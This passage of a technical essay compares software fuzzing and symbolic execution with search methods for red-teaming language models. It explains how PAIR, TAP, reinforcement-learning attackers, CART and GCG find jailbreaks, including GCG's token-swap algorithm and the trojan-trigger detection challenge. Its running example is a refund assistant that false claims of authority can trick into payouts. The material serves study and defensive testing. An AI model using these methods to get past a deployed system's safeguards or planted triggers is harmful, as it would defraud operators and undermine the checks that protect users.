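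Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching and pruning from TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84 to 48 percent. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's rate, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Pruning suits the refund assistant, because an account has to be restored after each test. However, an odd prompt is never tested if the evaluator wrongly predicts that it will fail. TAP's queue also resembles the score-only version of AFL, since it keeps only the highest-scoring prompts.

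The last method trains the attacker model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) outlines how to do this with reinforcement learning. The model samples prompts, receives a reward based on how the target behaves, and has its weights adjusted so that well-rewarded prompts become more likely. This method needs no queue, because what the model has learned is in its weights. The paper uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the prompts in a batch with one another, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every prompt fails. If an attacker model sent the refund assistant 64 false claims of authority, each with a 1 in 200 chance of working, all 64 would fail 73 percent of the time. Training therefore starts slowly unless prompts succeed fairly often or the judge gives partial credit.

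| Method | What guides the next step | What survives | Cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Which code ran | Any input that did something new | One program run |
| LLM-Fuzzer | The judge's verdict | Templates that succeeded | One call each to the mutating model, target and judge |
| PAIR | The reply and the verdict | The history of one conversation | One call each to the attacker model, target and judge |
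| TAP | The evaluator's scores | The highest-scoring prompts | An attacker and an evaluator call per variant, plus a target call and a second evaluator call if it survives pruning |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards across a batch | The attacker model's new weights | A batch of attacker, target and judge calls, plus a training update |

None of the four language-model methods keeps a prompt because it drew a new kind of reply. PAIR's attacker model may follow up on an unusual refusal, but it has at most two more attempts to do so.

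### Readable tricks, and why one takes over

Attacker models write fluent text, so they tend to find failures that a person could understand and reuse, such as those caused by a claim of false authority or a fictional setting. Chao and colleagues modelled PAIR on social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking rules. The prompts often work on more than one request. LLM-Fuzzer's best template, for example, succeeded on 89 percent of the test questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prompts carry over less reliably to other models. Those that PAIR found on GPT-4 worked 65 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 2 percent on Llama 2.

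The refund assistant's vulnerability to claims of authority is the kind of fault these methods can find, given enough attempts. PAIR's 90 queries would probably not be enough. Even if every query claimed authority, the chance of at least one payout would be only 36 percent. The randomness also makes scores unreliable, because after one trial a prompt that works once in 200 attempts usually looks the same as one that never works.

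Once an attack works, the search tends to repeat it. Suppose that posing as a regional director works once in 150 attempts, and claiming approval by telephone works once in 300. An attacker model that splits its attempts equally between the two succeeds once in 200, while one that always poses as the director succeeds once in 150. Training that rewards only success therefore favors dropping the telephone claim, even though the shop would want to know about both.

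Pools of templates narrow for a similar reason, since successful templates get picked more often and produce more descendants. Yu and colleagues tried two standard selection rules that favor successful templates, and found that most new templates came from a few ancestors. Picking at random kept more variety, but the best template worked on only 34 percent of questions for Llama 2, compared with 54 percent under one of the standard rules. Their own rule sometimes picks an older template instead of its latest descendant, and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent. Its best template worked on 58 percent of questions, and it spread the search over more ancestors. But two templates with different ancestors may rely on the same trick.

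AFLFast avoids this problem by counting how many inputs have taken each path and shifting effort to the less-used ones. A red-teaming search could do the same only if the tester first supplied something to count, such as a list of excuses or types of behaviour. MAP-Elites and its language-model version, Rainbow Teaming, keep the best case found for each type. A simpler remedy is to stop rewarding an excuse after the search has confirmed it a few times. For the refund assistant, the judge would still record every payout to a supposed regional director, but the search would get no reward for finding another.

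### CART: adaptive tests against a fixed set

Many evaluations send the same list of prompts to every model, without searching for new ones. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft Research in September 2026, compared that approach with an adaptive one on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The tests used 4,090 stored cases in three groups: 76 based on known security risks, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents that use tools. The baseline sent each stored prompt unchanged. CART built new prompts from the cases, in runs of 1,000 rounds for the first two groups and 3,200 for the agents. Claude wrote the new prompts, and Gemini judged the replies in both conditions.

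CART first tries each of 12 risk categories once. It then chooses categories by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each category from a distribution based on its record so far and picks the category with the highest number. For a category with *f* failures in *n* tests, the distribution is Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1). The draw averages 0.42 for a category with four failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with none in ten. After a single test with no failure, the average is still 0.33, so CART doesn't abandon the category. Each round takes about three model calls, and rounds must run in order because each depends on the one before.

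For every model with a replay baseline, CART produced a higher failure rate than replaying the stored prompts. The gap was largest for agents, where replay found almost no failures. Failures here include false statements and needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 pairings of seven prompt writers and seven judges. Replay gave failure rates between 0 and 5.5 percent, depending on the judge, while the adaptive runs ranged from 8 to 77 percent. The choice of prompt writer mattered most. GPT-5.5 averaged 58 percent in that role, and the next best model, Grok 4.3, averaged 26 percent. The judge could also matter a lot. With GPT-5.5 writing the prompts, the rate was 28 percent when Claude judged and 77 percent when Gemini did.

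These gaps don't measure how much CART gains by learning from earlier results, partly because it deliberately returns to weak categories. Suppose a model fails half the tests in two of the 12 categories and none in the others. Tests spread evenly over the categories would give a failure rate of 8 percent. If two thirds of the tests went to the two weak categories, the rate would be 33 percent, even if the search found no new weakness.

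CART also has a strong model rewrite the prompts, which might raise the failure rate even if that model had no access to results. A third condition, with rewriting but no memory, would have separated the effect of rewriting from that of memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate each component's contribution, and they give no confidence intervals.

The judging also calls for caution. Six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9 percent of them, but no people checked the verdicts, and the LEST study showed that agreement between models is weak evidence. CART gives good reason to rewrite stored prompts and follow up on them, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often these models fail in ordinary use.

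The study also shows how quickly an adaptive search narrows. In one run of 99 rounds, the initial scan of 12 rounds produced no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the scan went to two categories. CART tries to prevent near-copies by showing the prompt writer short descriptions of the 12 most recent and five highest-risk tests, and requiring it to change features such as the persona, language or format. This makes failures less likely to depend on one particular wording, but the search can still use most of its rounds on the same weakness, and an old idea can return once its description drops off the list.

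### Faults that stay out of reach

A search from outside can miss a fault because the judge never rewards it. If the judge checks only the payment log, a search against the refund assistant will move towards inputs that produce payments, even if other inputs make the assistant falsely promise refunds.

Faults that take several steps are also hard to find. Suppose the assistant stopped applying its limit after a customer cancelled three orders in one conversation. PAIR could not build up to this fault over several prompts, because the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. An attacker model that held longer conversations could find it, but a judge that rewards only payouts would not reward the first two cancellations. In ordinary software, each cancellation might run new code, and AFL would then keep the input and mutate it further.

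The rare token sequence is even harder to find. Random search at 1,000 guesses a second would take more than 30,000 years on average. An attacker model is unlikely to do better, because it writes ordinary sentences. If it did produce something close, TAP's evaluator would probably prune it.

Even partial progress would be hard to detect from outside. Suppose adding one correct token to a claim of authority raised the chance of a payout from 1 in 200 to 1 in 150. The tester would have to run the message about 33,000 times each with and without the token to detect that difference reliably, and there are 100,000 tokens to try.

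## Searching with the target's internals: constraint solving and gradients

A tester who can see inside the target may find faults that a search from outside misses. Testers can use a program's code to solve for an input that triggers a fault, while with a language model's weights they usually follow gradients to search for one.

### KLEE: copying the program at every branch

KLEE, one of the three tools that failed on the loop programs, does much better on ordinary software. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented it in *KLEE* (2008). Whenever a branch can go either way, the tool copies the program's state and follows both directions. It also treats risky operations as hidden branches. Before a division, for example, it checks whether any input that satisfies the path condition would make the divisor zero. If one would, KLEE saves that input as a test case and continues, assuming the divisor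 is not zero.

The copies add up quickly. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on Coreutils, a set of 89 standard Unix programs that includes `ls` and `sort`, with a memory limit of one gigabyte. The peak number of simultaneous states averaged 51,385 per program and reached 95,982 in the worst case.

Solver queries are the other main bottleneck. They took up 92 percent of the running time until Cadar and colleagues added two shortcuts. One leaves out conditions that are irrelevant to a query. If the path condition is *i* < *j*, *j* < 20 and *k* > 0, the solver doesn't need *k* to determine whether *i* can be 20. The other shortcut reuses earlier answers. If *i* < 10 and *i* = 10 have no joint solution, they still have none after the program adds *j* = 12. Together the shortcuts cut the average number of queries from 13,717 to 699, and the running time from 300 seconds to 20.

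In about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that covered 84.5 percent of the lines in Coreutils. The developers' own tests, built up over 15 years, covered 67.7 percent. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, ten of them in Coreutils. One had been in `pr`, which lays out text for printing, since at least 1992. If the text contained backspaces, the program could calculate a negative position on the line and then write up to 2*T* − 1 characters into a space meant for *T*.

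KLEE's tests covered more code than the developers' tests but were weaker in one way. KLEE checks for memory errors, failed assertions and similar faults, while the developers' tests usually check that the output is correct. Cadar and colleagues partly made up for this by running two versions of the same tool on the same symbolic input and asserting that their outputs match. This showed that one version of `comm`, which compares files, treated two different files as identical. If the solver finds no input on a path that makes the outputs differ, it has proved that the versions agree on that path, which ordinary differential testing can't do.

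### SAGE: many tests from one run

Microsoft's SAGE uses concolic execution to test Windows programs that read files. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar explain that SAGE records a real run on a well-formed file, then replays the run with a symbol for each byte. Large applications execute hundreds of millions of instructions in a run, which makes the replay slow. In one search on a media parser, each replay took about 25 minutes, while an ordinary test took seconds.

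SAGE therefore generates as many tests as it can from each replay. The simplest concolic search reverses only the last condition of a run, so it gets at most one new input. SAGE uses what Godefroid and colleagues call a generational search, which reverses each condition in turn while keeping those before it. Starting the pricing program from *q* = 1 and *c* = 0 gives two new inputs: *q* = 11, *c* = 0 and *q* = 1, *c* = 90207. Replaying the first of these and reversing its coupon condition gives *q* = 11, *c* = 90207, which takes the last of the program's four paths. In each new run, the search reverses only conditions that come after the one it reversed to produce that run, so it doesn't generate the same path twice.

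On the media parser, six replays produced 1,253 tests, and 15 of them crashed the program. A search that reversed only the last condition produced 18 tests in about the same ten hours, and none crashed it.

SAGE also rediscovered a serious bug that Microsoft had urgently patched in April 2007, in the code that reads animated cursors. Only a file with at least two records of a certain type could trigger the bug. Microsoft had fuzzed the code extensively, but every seed file had only one such record. SAGE also started from a file with one, but it turned another part of the file into a second record and crashed the program after 7,706 tests.

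*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) describes SAGE's use at Microsoft from 2007 to 2012. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the other methods had already missed these bugs. The figure therefore measures what SAGE added to other testing, not how many bugs it would have found by itself.

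The early experiments also showed that coverage can keep rising without exposing new crashes. Several searches found all their distinct crashes early, though Godefroid and colleagues had expected more to appear as the tests reached new code.

### Where constraint solving breaks down

Path explosion affects ordinary programs too. Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so 17 branches give 131,072 paths, more than the largest number of states KLEE held at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *SAVIOR* that concolic execution often enters loops and other code with very many paths. SAGE limits how many times it reverses the same branch, and drops conditions that others from the same branch already imply. Bounimova and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can make SAGE miss bugs.

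Many of the paths are also impossible. In one run of a large Office application, SAGE tried to reverse 25,958 conditions, and 22,978 of the resulting formulas had no solution. Late conditions in a run are especially hard to reverse, because the new input must still satisfy all the earlier ones.

Some conditions are too complicated to solve efficiently, so in these experiments SAGE replaced the results of multiplication, division and bitwise operations with the values from the recorded run. If a program multiplied two input bytes, 6 and 7, SAGE would treat the product as 42 even after changing one of the bytes. The new input might then take a different path from the one SAGE predicted. Godefroid and colleagues often saw this happen in more than 60 percent of tests. SAGE still found bugs, because an input that takes an unexpected path can crash the program too.

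KLEE also can't analyze a program's use of files or network connections unless someone describes how they behave. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to simulate roughly 40 operating-system functions, and their simulated file system had only one directory. The refund assistant would require a similar simulation of the shop's order and payment systems.

### Solving for activation patterns

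For a neural network, the nearest equivalent of solving a path condition is to solve for an activation pattern, which records which units are on and which are off. A small network shows how this works. It has one input *x*, between 0 and 10, two units *h*₁ and *h*₂, and an output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 3), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 7), *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

Once the pattern is fixed, the output is a simple formula.

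| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Inputs that give this pattern | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | *x* ≤ 3 | 0 |
| on | off | 3 < *x* ≤ 7 | *x* − 3 |
| on | on | *x* > 7 | 11 − *x* |
| off | on | none | – |

If an output above 3 counts as a failure, a solver can return *x* = 7, which gives 4. It can also prove that no input gives more than 4.

DeepConcolic, a tool from 2018, applies this idea to image classifiers one run at a time. It runs the network on an image, chooses a unit, and solves for a nearby image that changes that unit's state. Network verifiers try to prove that no input within a certain range causes a failure, for example that no tiny change to an image alters its label. Many calculate upper and lower limits for each unit so they don't have to check every pattern.

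This doesn't scale to a language model. A model with 32 layers of 10,000 units each has 32 million unit values in a single run on a 100-token prompt, one for each unit at each token. Upper and lower limits help less in such a deep network, because they tend to widen from layer to layer until they rule out almost nothing.

Fixing the pattern wouldn't make the formulas simple either. Many language models use units that change smoothly and have no clear "off" state. Their attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also multiply values that depend on the input and apply exponentials to them. Even if a solver found suitable numbers for the first layer, they might not correspond to real tokens.

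### Angora: following a slope to the branch

Software testers also use gradients to get past difficult branches. Hybrid fuzzers such as Driller, QSYM and SymCC use symbolic execution for this, but *Angora* (2018) presents a fuzzer that uses gradient descent. In the pricing program, the fuzzer could gradually reduce the distance between `key` and 90210 to zero.

The search has to treat input bytes that belong to the same number as one value. If the lowest byte of the coupon is 255 and the search adds one to it, the byte returns to 0. Unless the next byte also changes, the coupon falls by 255 instead of rising by one. Angora therefore tries to infer which bytes form a number and what type of number it is.

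This approach needs only a measurable distance whose changes can guide the search, so it can sometimes meet conditions that a solver can't handle. It still fails on hash functions. *Angora* also points out that some code runs only when the input is long enough, and that neither gradient descent nor symbolic execution shows when to lengthen the input. Gradient searches on language models usually avoid this problem by fixing the number of tokens in advance.

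### How GCG chooses its tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, one of the best-known gradient searches for language models. The tester starts with a request that the target would refuse and adds a suffix of placeholder tokens, typically 20. The tester also chooses a target reply, made up of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₕ. The loss is

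*L* = −log *p*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₕ | prompt and suffix),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives exactly that reply. To calculate *p*, GCG multiplies the probability of each token in the reply, given everything before it. Suppose the target reply for the refund assistant is a three-token command that pays out 150 dollars, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Then *p* is 0.004 and the loss is about 5.5. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.1, the loss falls to about 3.2.

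Even without gradients, a tester can use the loss to detect small improvements that are very hard to see from outside, such as a rise in the chance of a payout from 1 in 200 to 1 in 150. If the assistant always made the payment with the same command and wrote nothing before it, the losses would be 5.30 and 5.01, and the tester could calculate each with one run instead of about 33,000. This requires only the output probabilities, so grey-box access can be enough. In practice, the assistant might make the same payment through many replies, and the loss would measure the probability of only one.

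GCG uses the gradient to help choose which tokens to try. A model looks up each token in a table of numbers, which is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. GCG calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry in this list. If *g*ₐ is the derivative for the current token and *g*ᵦ the derivative for a possible replacement, the swap should change the loss by roughly *g*ᵦ − *g*ₐ. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token at every position in the suffix.

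GCG then repeats four steps:

1. At each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Choose 512 of the swaps at random.
3. Run the model with each swap and calculate the actual loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The name includes "greedy" because the last step takes the best available swap without planning ahead. The published algorithm makes that swap even if all 512 candidates would increase the loss.

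Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on each 20-token suffix, which takes 256,000 evaluations of the model. Nasr and colleagues cite this amount of computation as one of the method's drawbacks. PAIR sends the target at most 90 prompts by default. But one GCG evaluation usually takes less computation than one PAIR query, because the model only scores a known reply instead of writing a new one.

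With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about two million possible single swaps. The gradient lets GCG test only 512 of them in each step. GCG also benefits from considering all the positions at once. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chooses one position at a time and tests swaps only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, it made Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string in 3 percent of tests, compared with 57 percent for GCG.

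### Suffixes nobody would write

GCG's loss doesn't reward readable text, and most possible suffixes are gibberish. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of possible inputs as the sum of *V*ˢ over every length *S* up to the maximum, where *V* is the vocabulary size. For up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10¹⁰⁰. GCG can end up almost anywhere in this space, which makes it useful for finding faults like the rare token sequence. It is poor at finding the excuses customers are likely to use, although a customer could paste in a suffix that somebody else published.

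Many of the suffixes also depend on the model used to find them. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two versions of Vicuna, an open model, then tried them on other models with 388 harmful requests. On GPT-4, the better of two suffixes succeeded on 34.5 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the requests alone. It never succeeded on Claude 2. Trying several suffixes on each request, including some optimized on more models, raised the rates to 46.9 percent for GPT-4 and 2.1 percent for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest the suffixes may have worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

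Searching for longer can make a suffix less effective on other models. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the models used for the search levelled off. The search had probably begun to exploit quirks of those models.

If the shop rents its model from a company that doesn't share the weights, it can't run GCG directly on the refund assistant, but it can optimize suffixes on an open model and try them on the assistant. A suffix that works would reveal a real fault, but a suffix might fail only because the two models are too different.

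### Planted triggers and accidental ones

The rare token sequence in the refund assistant resembles a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model. The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested whether searches could find such triggers. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) describes the task, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results.

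The organizers trained 1,000 triggers into a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received the weights, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using no more than two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when given the submitted trigger. Another measured how much the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller of two models, with 1.4 billion parameters:

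| Search | Match with the target string | Resemblance to planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another gradient search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences in a similar style | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target string, but the team's triggers resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did. The score of 0.167 measures overlapping fragments of text, and unrelated sentences often share a few words, so it doesn't mean that the team recovered one trigger in six.

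The searches missed the planted triggers partly because other strings worked better. Maloyan and colleagues found that in models from the development phase, a search starting from a planted trigger could easily find a string with a lower loss. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models, but it still happened in some cases. The participants tried several other loss functions, and none singled out the planted triggers.

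Simple evolutionary searches that used only the model's outputs also produced the target strings, so access to the weights was not essential. Some knowledge of the planted triggers helped, though. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won one of the tracks and described their experience in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). Maloyan and colleagues credit them with discovering that a search converged much faster if it started from a known trigger, even one for an unrelated target string.

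A gradient search might find a string that disables the refund assistant's approval rule, but that string would probably not be the planted sequence. If the shop filtered out only that string, the planted sequence would still work. Finding such a string also wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the model. Zou and colleagues made Vicuna produce 88 percent of the exact harmful strings they tested, though nobody had planted triggers for them.

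The challenge was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the participants already knew the target strings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the same competition, questions whether current methods are suitable for reliable audits and notes that researchers still need to check whether the result holds for larger models.

### When the target reply or the gradient misleads

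GCG's loss measures the probability of a chosen reply, which may not match the failure that the tester cares about. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agreed to the request and restated it, rather than a complete harmful answer, because a request can have many such answers. The word "Sure" alone would have been too easy a target, because a suffix could produce it with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

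Even a longer opening doesn't guarantee what the rest of the reply will say. If the shop chose "Your refund of 150 dollars is on its way" as the target reply, the search might produce that sentence but no payment. The command that issues the payment would be a better target.

A weak judge can hide this problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". That rule would count a refund assistant as broken if it only asked for the order number, and would count a reply as safe if it gave full instructions for a crime but mentioned that it was illegal.

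The gradient's estimate of a swap can also be wrong. Suppose the loss along the path from one token to another is 5 − 2*t* + 3*t*², where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is −2, so the estimated loss after the swap is 3, down from 5. The actual loss is 6.

GCG catches this mistake when it tests the swap. But if the gradient wrongly ranks a useful token below the top 256, GCG won't try that token in that step, so it can't catch the error. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this cutoff excludes more than 99 percent of them at each position.

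Results from Llama 2 suggest that GCG often misses working suffixes. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each harmful request, they succeeded on 56 percent of the requests. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests together succeeded on 84 percent of 100 new ones. The two sets of requests were not the same, but the gap is so large that many of the individual searches probably missed a suffix that would have worked.

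Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searches that work directly with text. But their own gradient attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against RPO, a defense that adds a protective prompt. Results depend heavily on how well the tester sets up the search. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the published GCG code scored 0.068 for producing the target strings, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. Before treating a failed search as evidence that the assistant is safe, the shop should run the same search on a copy with a known weakness and check that it finds something.

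## Comparing search methods fairly, and what the comparisons found

One GCG run on a 20-token suffix takes 256,000 evaluations of the target. A tester could use the same computation to send thousands of ordinary messages, so whether the run is worthwhile depends mostly on how rare the fault is. Software testers have studied the same trade-off between random tests, which take little computation, and systematic ones, which take much more.

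### How much a systematic test may cost

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares two idealised testers. The program's inputs fall into *k* regions, and in each region either every input triggers the same error or no input triggers an error. The random tester picks inputs blindly, and each test takes one unit of time. The systematic tester analyses the program and never tests a region twice, but each test takes *c* units. Neither tester knows in advance which regions contain errors.

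Suppose the testers want to reach regions that together hold a share *x* of all inputs. The systematic tester needs about *xk* tests, which take *cxk* units of time. The random tester wastes some tests on regions it has already reached. After *n* random tests, a region that holds a share *p* of the inputs is still unreached with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected unreached share. This product never exceeds about 1/(*en*), whatever the size of the region (*e* is about 2.718). The *k* regions together therefore leave at most *k*/(*en*) unreached, and the random tester needs at most *k*/(*e*(1 − *x*)) tests. Comparing the two times gives a limit on *c*:

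*c* < 1 / (*e* · *x* · (1 − *x*)).

If a systematic test takes longer than this limit, random testing is faster on average. For *x* = 0.9, the limit is 4.1 times as long as a random test takes, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. The limit rises to 37 times for *x* = 0.99 and 368 times for *x* = 0.999, because random tests rarely reach the last small regions.

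The number of regions cancels out, so a bigger program doesn't raise the limit. If the analysis takes longer as programs grow, random testing must eventually become more efficient. One remedy is to generate many tests from each analysis, as SAGE does. Its 25-minute replays of the media parser produced so many tests that the analysis averaged only about seven seconds per test.

A tester who wants to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time faces a different limit. If the time allows *n* random tests and the smallest region with an error holds a share *q* of the inputs, systematic testing finds more errors only if

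*c* < *n* / (*k* · (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)).

The pricing program has two regions, the coupon that crashes it and all other coupons, and *q* is 1 in 2³². In five days, a random tester can run about 2³² tests, which gives it a 63 percent chance of finding the coupon. The limit on *c* is then about 3.4 billion, so a systematic test could take almost four days and still be the better choice. In the loop program, half of the digits trigger the fault. With time for only two random tests, the limit is 1.33. The three symbolic execution tools failed on this program even after half an hour.

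Both limits assume an ideal systematic tester. Real tools usually group inputs by their path through the code, which doesn't always separate inputs that trigger a fault from those that don't. In their simulations, Böhme and Paul found that systematic tests may have to be much faster than the limits suggest. However, each systematic test could take much longer when the program had a few huge input regions and very many tiny ones. Real programs often look like this, since most inputs follow the same few paths.

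The analysis also assumes that an input always gives the same result, which isn't true of the refund assistant. Böhme and Paul allow a test to include anything needed to make a run repeatable, such as the order in which parallel parts of a program execute. A tester with a copy of the model could treat the random seed as part of the input in the same way. But a false claim of authority would work with only about one seed in 200, so a systematic tester who tried each message with one seed would usually miss the fault.

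### The break-even point for the refund assistant

We can choose between searching from outside and running GCG with a simpler calculation. If each outside attempt triggers a fault with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Suppose a GCG run is sure to succeed and each of its 256,000 evaluations takes as much compute as one outside attempt. The GCG run uses less compute on average only if *p* is below 1 in 256,000.

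Neither assumption is realistic, because an outside attempt usually costs more than a GCG evaluation and gradient runs often fail. If an outside attempt costs as much as *r* evaluations and a gradient run succeeds with probability *s*, the break-even point is

*p* = *r* · *s* / 256,000.

With *r* = 20 and *s* = 0.5, this is 1 in 25,600. A tester who doesn't know *s* can estimate it by running the search several times on copies of the model with planted weaknesses.

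For the broad fault in the refund assistant, *p* is 1 in 200 if every attempt claims authority, so the first payout takes 200 attempts on average. Even if each attempt uses as much compute as 100 evaluations, the total is 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of one gradient run. If only one message in ten claimed authority, the total would be 200,000, slightly less than one run.

Random sampling takes 10¹⁵ attempts on average to find the narrow fault. A GCG run makes 256,000 attempts, so if each attempt takes the same compute, GCG would be more efficient than random sampling even if only one run in a billion succeeded. But if the three tokens have no effect unless all three are present, the gradient gives no guidance and GCG amounts to random guessing. About one run in 4 billion would then succeed, making GCG no more efficient than random sampling. GCG is more efficient only if partial matches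 lower the loss.

The number of goals matters too. A suffix that works on 25 different requests takes only one search to find, and so does a reusable jailbreak template. Counting search effort separately for each request would leave out this saving.

### What makes a comparison fair

Break-even calculations depend on measured success rates and costs, and badly designed experiments can make both inaccurate. When Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in 2018, they found problems with every paper's evaluation. They recommended giving each fuzzer the same time and starting inputs, repeating every run, testing whether the differences could be due to chance, and counting known bugs instead of crashes. Google's FuzzBench service made some of these practices routine by running fuzzers many times on the same programs under the same conditions.

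Repetition matters because the time to find a bug varies so much between runs. Suppose two identical fuzzers look for a bug that is equally likely to turn up at any moment. If each runs once, there is a two in three chance that one will find the bug at least twice as fast as the other, and an 18 percent chance that one will be at least ten times as fast. A single run of each could therefore make one fuzzer look much better than the other even though they are identical.

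Red-teaming studies usually compare attack success rates, which adds further problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It says the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing and must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

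Red-teaming studies make a similar mistake when they compare how often one attack succeeds on a single attempt with how often another succeeds at least once in many attempts. Suppose one attack works 40 percent of the time and another works 1 percent. If the stronger attack gets one attempt at each request and the weaker one gets 100, the study will report 40 percent for the stronger attack and 63 percent for the weaker one.

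Even when two assistants have the same single-attempt rate, their rates after many attempts can differ greatly. Suppose each complies with 10 percent of harmful requests on the first attempt, but one has a 10 percent chance of complying with any request, while the other always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. After 50 attempts at each request, the first assistant will have complied at least once with about 99.5 percent of them, and the second still with only 10 percent. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its replies more random, barely changed the average single-attempt rate except at the highest settings. But it greatly changed how the chances of success were distributed among the requests.

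The second condition fails when the judge is unreliable, particularly if it makes more mistakes with one attack than another. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues), a large comparison of attacks, shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the description it is given of the behavior to look for. The researchers tested a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark on saved replies. The judge flagged 83 to 94 percent of the replies as harmful when the description was the attack's rewritten prompt, but only 3 to 18 percent of the same replies when the description was the original harmful request.

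To compare search methods fairly, the shop would start with several copies of the refund assistant, each with a planted fault of known frequency. Each method would get the same budget, which would also cover failed runs and calls to the attacker model and judge. The shop would repeat the searches and check the payments against the approvals on file. It could then see which method found each fault for the least money, instead of combining easy and hard faults in one success rate.

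### A fuzzer against an AI that reads code

Software teams can compare tools on real bugs more easily, because a developer's fix is some evidence that a report was correct. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) uses Google's records to compare two tools that test V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep is an AI agent that reads new code changes and writes a test case for each suspected bug. Both send their findings to the same system, which sorts the crashes and files bug reports.

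The winner over the six months from April to September 2026 depends on what one counts.

| What the count includes | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports tagged as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that were not duplicates or intended behavior, and led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's lead in the second row includes duplicates and reports that developers could not act on. In one case, the system filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test case no longer crashed V8. Developers had probably fixed the bug in response to another report, but the system had not recognized the duplicate because the two crashes' call stacks differed slightly.

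Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for BigSleep. The difference of eight is about what one would expect from chance. Groß did not compare costs, so the result also can't show which system is better value for money. Google had put some work into making the fuzzing system efficient but had not done the same for BigSleep.

The overlap is more useful to a team deciding whether to run both tools. Only 25 percent of the specific bugs reported in production overlapped. Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug found by one tool before the other can find it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60 percent. Even on that estimate, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both.

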